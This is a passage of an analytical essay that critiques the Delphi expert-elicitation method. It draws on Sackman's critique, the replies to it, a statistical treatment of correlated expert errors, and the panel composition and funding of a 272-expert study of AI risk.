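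A Delphi result can misrepresent even what the panellists think if they answer in a hurry. Sackman, who wrote the best-known attack on the Delphi method, timed himself as a panellist in a Bell Canada study of home communication services. He answered 207 questions in 65 minutes, about 19 seconds each, and told the organiser he had no confidence in his answers. Ratings given at that speed may not match what the same people would say after more thought. Panellists in the 272-expert study could reconsider in two later rounds, but the text of the paper gives no figure for how many changed their ratings.

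Vague questions are a worse problem, because panelists may interpret them differently and have no shared opinion to report. Sackman's example is "When will mass information utilities become commonplace?" Someone thinking of printed books would answer the sixteenth century, while someone thinking of interactive computer services in the home might have said the 1980s. The median of these answers would not represent anyone's view. The phrase "pragmatic mitigations" caused a milder version of this problem in the 272-expert study.

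A well-run panel can establish what specialists believe. Officials often need to know this, for example to find out whether a worry is confined to a few people. But opinions can change quickly when the technology does, and Saeri and colleagues suggest repeating the questions over time to track how expert judgement changes with AI capabilities.

### When agreement is evidence of truth

Experts can agree because they have all seen good evidence, or because they copied one another, trained in the same place or stand to gain from the same answer. The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?* (2013), argues that a consensus deserves trust when shared knowledge is the best explanation for it. He looks at whether the people who agree mean the same thing by their terms and apply the same standards of evidence, whether their evidence comes from several methods, and whether they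 have different backgrounds and interests. For a panel, these criteria roughly amount to competence, independence and diversity.

Competence matters because adding members can make a majority either more or less likely to be right. Suppose 101 people independently answer a yes-or-no question, and each has a 55% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 84% of the time. If each has only a 45% chance, the majority will be right about 16% of the time, and asking more people will lower that share further.

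Helmer and his RAND colleague Nicholas Rescher gave the main argument for expecting experts to judge the future competently. *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning* (OBrien, 1978) summarises their view that the social sciences have only rough generalisations, whose limits nobody can fully write down. Someone has to judge whether a generalisation fits a particular case, and experts have background knowledge that helps them do so. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that experts have enough of that knowledge on any particular question. OBrien cites eight sets of expert forecasts of US national output from 1953 to 1963, which were off by $10 billion on average. Forecasts that assumed output would grow by as much as it had the year before were off by $12 billion on average.

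A 1938 experiment described by Sackman shows why independence matters. Douglas McGregor asked 246 people to estimate next year's membership of the US Communist Party. The middle half of their answers ran from 100,000 to 1,000,000. He then gave them membership figures for the past five years that were all five times too large. The middle half of the new answers ran from 160,000 to 180,000, while another group, given the correct figures, mostly answered between 33,000 and 38,000. The misled group agreed closely but was wrong by a factor of about five because its members had all relied on the same false figures.

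AI experts are in a better position than McGregor's subjects because they can question their sources. But they read many of the same reports and work with the same few models, so one influential test that exaggerates what AI systems can do may push up many of their estimates together. Diversity helps because people with different training and employers are less likely to rely on the same source.

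### How many independent judges a panel contains

Statisticians can put a number on this loss of independence. Suppose *n* judges estimate a quantity, their errors have the same variance σ², and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of *r*. The correlation is 0 if one judge's error gives no clue to another's, and 1 if they always make the same error. The variance of the error in their average is then σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *m* fully independent judges would have an error variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

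*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For the 214 people who finished the 272-expert study, a correlation of 0.3 would give 214/64.9, or about 3.3 independent judges.

| Correlation of errors | Panel of 20 | Panel of 214 | Limit for any panel size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 214 | none |
| 0.01 | 16.8 | 68.4 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

If experts' errors have a correlation of *r*, a panel's average judgment can be no more accurate than that of 1/*r* independent experts. At a correlation of 0.3, a panel of a million people would be only slightly more accurate than a panel of 20. Adding members from a different field would help more, because they might lower the correlation.

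Nobody knows the true correlation for this panel, so the 0.3 is only an illustration. To measure the correlation, researchers would need the panellists' answers to many similar questions whose true answers are known, which they can't get for unprecedented catastrophes. The formula also assumes that every pair of judges is equally correlated, whereas a real panel may contain several camps, each with its own shared mistakes.

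The published intervals don't account for errors that panellists share. For dangerous capabilities, the interval of 16.9% to 26.4% implies a standard deviation of about 27 points among individual answers and, if the panellists are independent, a standard error of about 2.5 points for their mean. A shared error moves all the answers together and adds nothing to the spread, so the interval can't reflect it. If the errors had a correlation of 0.3, a spread of 27 points would mean a total standard deviation of about 27/√0.7, or 32 points, for each person's error. The panel would then be equivalent to about 3.3 independent panellists, giving a standard error of about 32/√3.3, or 18 points. This is rough, because probabilities can't fall below zero, but it suggests that the true uncertainty could be several times larger than the interval implies.

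### How feedback changes the count

Feedback makes panellists' errors more alike because they all read the same summary. But it can also make each panellist more accurate by providing facts and arguments they lacked. The panel's average improves if the second effect is larger.

Suppose 20 panellists make estimates with typical errors (standard deviations) of 10 points, and the correlation between their errors is 0.1. The typical error of their average is 3.8 points. During feedback, one panellist points out something most of the others had overlooked, and typical individual errors fall to 6 points. If the correlation rises to 0.3, the typical error of the average falls to 3.5 points. If it rises to 0.5, the typical error of the average grows to 4.3 points, although the individual panellists are more accurate. In both cases the panel is equivalent to fewer independent judges than before, so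 a drop in that number doesn't prove that feedback did harm.

Miriam Solomon, another philosopher, warns in *Groupthink versus the Wisdom of Crowds* (2006) that deliberation can make a group's judgement worse, and that combining separate opinions sometimes works better. She values dissent because dissenters often rely on data or insights that the group would lose in reaching consensus. On her view, organisers should keep the first-round answers and the minority's reasons even when the final round ends in agreement. Dalkey found that opinions usually converge with each round, so this information is hardest to find in the last one.

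### Sackman's case against Delphi

Harold Sackman published *Delphi Assessment* in 1974 through RAND, where the method began. He had examined about 150 Delphi studies and compiled roughly 200 criticisms of them. He concluded that organisations should stop using conventional Delphi until experiments had established its principles, though he allowed that it might have some value as an informal way to generate ideas.

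Sackman's most serious charge was that Delphi produces "specious consensus". He thought authentic consensus comes from people teaching one another and arguing until they understand the issue better. Delphi panellists instead receive a median that they know the organisers will treat as the best estimate, so in effect they learn the "correct" answer. Those who hold out must answer the same questions again, and Sackman thought that even die-hards would give in to spare everyone the tedium. He argued that only first-round answers count as independent opinions.

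He compared the process with an experiment Muzafer Sherif ran in the 1930s. In a dark room, a point of light seems to move, and people who estimate the movement on their own give very different figures. When they hear one another's estimates, they soon settle on a common value, although the light never moves.

Sackman also doubted that experts could predict social and technological change better than anyone else. He cited a Bell Canada study by Michael Bedford, in which 25 housewives and 26 experts gave very similar answers about future communication services in the home. In earlier research by Kaplan, Skogstad and Girshick, the better-informed half of a group got 56% of short-term predictions right and the other half 50%, a difference that was not statistically significant. When Sackman asked his graduate students to rank the events from Gordon and Helmer's 1964 study, their order typically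 correlated at about 0.70 with the expert panel's.

His other complaint was that nobody is accountable if a Delphi result turns out to be wrong. The organisers only report what the experts said, the experts are anonymous, and the official who acts on the findings can claim to have followed the best advice available.

### Replies to Sackman

In 1975, *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* published an issue of replies to Sackman's report. According to OBrien, Helmer called the report a "singularly vituperative attack" that rested almost entirely on misconception, though he admitted that many criticisms of Delphi were justified and that the method needed much more research. Brian Twiss thought that Sackman's conclusions lacked empirical support, but that RAND's decision to publish them had lent them some credibility.

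Some of Sackman's evidence is weaker than his conclusions require. His students' rankings agreed with the experts', but this does not show whether either group was right. He described the exercise as informal, and the students had answered some six years after the experts. Several of his comparisons were also too small to detect a moderate advantage for experts. In Campbell's study of economic indices, the more experienced group was more accurate in 20 comparisons and less accurate in 10, with two ties. Sackman concluded that there was no real difference because a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten, but the result is still weak evidence in favour of the experts.

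OBrien also cites a study by Paul Nutt in which groups of experts produced considerably better health plans than groups of consumers did. But OBrien concludes that most comparisons found little difference between the two kinds of group, and that Delphi's validity had still not been established after 25 years.

Sherif's dark room is a poor comparison where some panellists know something about the question. Nobody in the room had any information to share, since the light wasn't moving. In Dalkey's experiments, feedback moved the median towards the truth more often than away from it, which could hardly have happened if panellists had only been copying one another. The charge that nobody had tested the method no longer holds either. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* counts twelve studies in which Delphi groups beat averages of separate opinions and two in which they did worse. But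 most of those experiments used questions with checkable answers, so they do little to resolve Sackman's doubts about long-range forecasts.

Helmer (1977), in *Problems in futures research*, offers another defence of expert judgement, arguing that inherent constraints make it an essential part of studying the future. That may be true, and it is a good reason to ask experts about AI catastrophes for which no statistics exist, but it doesn't show that their answers are accurate. Researchers still need to know how often such judgements are wrong.

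Defenders can also make more modest claims for Delphi. Dayé recounts that its creators first saw it as a technique, then as a scientific method and finally as a tool. A tool for collecting opinions has to report them faithfully, but it need not give outsiders grounds for believing the result, as a scientific method must. Sackman did not object to researchers who made modest claims, and he cites a study of multinational computer systems whose organisers described their results as structured brainstorming. He objected to people who presented such results as the considered judgement of experts.

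The 272-expert study avoids some of the faults he listed. Saeri and colleagues described their severity levels in detail, published full probability distributions, and did not force agreement on the chance of catastrophe. His charge of specious consensus is harder to dismiss for the ratings of vulnerability and responsibility, because the paper reports agreement after feedback but not the first-round figures to compare it with.

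### Disagreements that data could settle

Accurate forecasts from an expert panel cannot by themselves justify a rule. Saeri and colleagues point out that better evidence could in principle settle disagreement about who is vulnerable to a risk, but not about who ought to be responsible for it. Responsibility depends on how much weight one gives to direct and remote causes and on where in the supply chain legal liability should fall.

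The single rating for responsibility combined a value judgement with questions about each actor's capability and its part in causing the harm, which are mostly matters of fact. If one panellist rates cloud companies 4 and another rates them 2, they may disagree about whether these companies can tell what their customers are doing, which an engineer could find out. Or they may agree about that and disagree about whether the companies have a duty to look. Vulnerability ratings also involve a value judgement, since someone must decide whether a fine on a developer counts as harm in the same way as an injury to a user.

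Expert estimates of the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI are also hard to check, because the evidence that would settle this factual question may come only with the catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues suggest that adversarial collaboration might resolve disagreements that Delphi could not. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tried it, the sceptics and the concerned participants hardly changed their views after 50 to 100 hours each, which gives little reason for confidence.

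The formula for independent judges counts errors, which can only be measured against a correct answer. Some philosophers believe that moral questions have correct answers, but nobody can check a panel's past record on them. When 90% of a panel agrees that developers should bear the most responsibility, readers learn what this group values and perhaps why. They cannot treat that agreement as they would treat 90% of thermometers showing the same temperature.

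### Whether experts have authority over values

According to OBrien, Gordon Welty doubted in the 1970s that expertise was relevant to forecasts about cultural values. Rescher had asked 58 senior scientists and science administrators how technological change would affect American values. Welty put the same questions to 192 engineering students and later to 43 sociology students, and found no significant differences between their answers and the original panel's.

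Whom the organisers ask about values can affect the result, because students and senior scientists may share an outlook that much of the public does not. In Nutt's health-planning experiment, the consumers produced more innovative plans, which the experts found unacceptable. If only the experts had rated the options, those ideas would have disappeared and the result would have looked like a consensus.

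But regulators can't judge values sensibly without knowing the facts, and the two are hard to separate. Jackson and colleagues found that technical and governance questions about AI risk models are "tightly coupled". Deciding who should check a model, for example, depends partly on what checking involves. Someone who has worked at a cloud company knows whether a duty to monitor customers would be cheap, intrusive or impossible, and regulators need to take that into account when judging whether the duty is fair.

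Regulators also have to interpret rules that refer to professional practice. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code of Practice for the EU's AI Act calls for "state of the art" risk modelling methods without defining them, and that there is no consensus on what they are. A panel could legitimately help to define them, because the question is mainly which methods specialists consider sound.

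This reply succeeds as long as the panel's values are one input among several. A regulator would need to see the value judgements separately from the forecasts, along with their spread and the reasons for them, and to hear from other groups. It would also have to give its own reasons for the limit it chose. In practice a panel may supply the only number available, and its advice then becomes the decision. Readers may also attribute outside values to the panel. The claim that a 10% chance of catastrophe is intolerable takes its limit from dam safety, but readers may easily assume that 272 experts endorsed it.

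The panel's estimates are not enough to justify a rule. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they set priorities by perceived danger, without comparing the costs and benefits of addressing each risk. They note that a catastrophic risk that nobody can reduce may call for restricting deployment or a moratorium, while a moderate risk that is easy to fix may deserve attention sooner. An official therefore can't choose among these responses based on a high estimate alone.

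Governments can ban something because they find the harm unacceptable in principle, without a numerical estimate. Jackson and colleagues note that treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines prohibit certain risks outright as categorically intolerable. Experts could help with a similar ban on some AI capability, for instance by explaining how inspectors would recognise a violation, but its authority would come from the governments that agreed to it.

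### Who sat on the panel and who paid

The make-up of a panel affects its accuracy, because people with similar backgrounds tend to make similar mistakes. It also affects the panel's legitimacy, meaning whether the people who have to live with a decision have reason to accept how it was made. A panel can be accurate and still lack legitimacy, as when a group of excellent engineers decides alone how much risk a town must bear.

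The 272 experts in Saeri and colleagues' study rated AI users and affected members of the public as the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks. But panellists qualified through their work or publications on AI risk, and the researchers did not recruit anyone to speak for the people affected. The panel was also 68% male, which they say is common in AI research, and mostly from Europe and North America. The panel's makeup matters little when it estimates how many deaths a cyberattack might cause, but it is a more serious weakness when the panel decides who should be responsible for preventing them.

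Sackman expected panels to favour their own fields, because organisers tend to recruit colleagues and acquaintances, who have an interest in making their subject look important. In the study of multinational computer systems, the organisers conceded that their 56 eminent panellists had probably been biased in this way. Researchers who study AI risk may likewise gain funding and attention if others think the risk is large, although many presumably chose the subject because they were already worried.

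Saeri and colleagues collected contributions anonymously and reported them only in aggregate, which they say limits how far individual interests could influence the results. Averaging dilutes the influence of one person's interest, but not of an interest that most of the panel shares, for the same reason that adding judges with correlated errors barely improves a forecast. Their decision to exclude anyone with competing interests from the design and analysis is a better safeguard.

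The funding raises a similar concern. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design. The bank belongs to one of the sectors that the panel rated most vulnerable, and banks use AI systems that other companies build. A bank could therefore benefit from rules that place most duties on developers, as the panel's responsibility ratings would suggest. There is no evidence that the bank steered the study towards this result, which agrees with how other industries treat manufacturers. But Saeri and colleagues do not say what the bank commented on or whether they changed anything in response, which would have been easy to report.

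Sackman wanted organisers to prove that their panel was not a narrow circle, and suggested putting the same questions to contrasting or even hostile groups. Juri Pill, whom OBrien also cites, saw no reason why Delphi should not collect the opinions of "mere people". Organisers of an AI study could follow both by putting the responsibility questions, with a plain account of the facts, to a panel of call-centre workers, patients and small-business owners. If that panel also placed most of the duty on developers and governments, a company that objected could no longer blame the choice of experts. If it did not, a regulator would know which judgements depended on who was asked.
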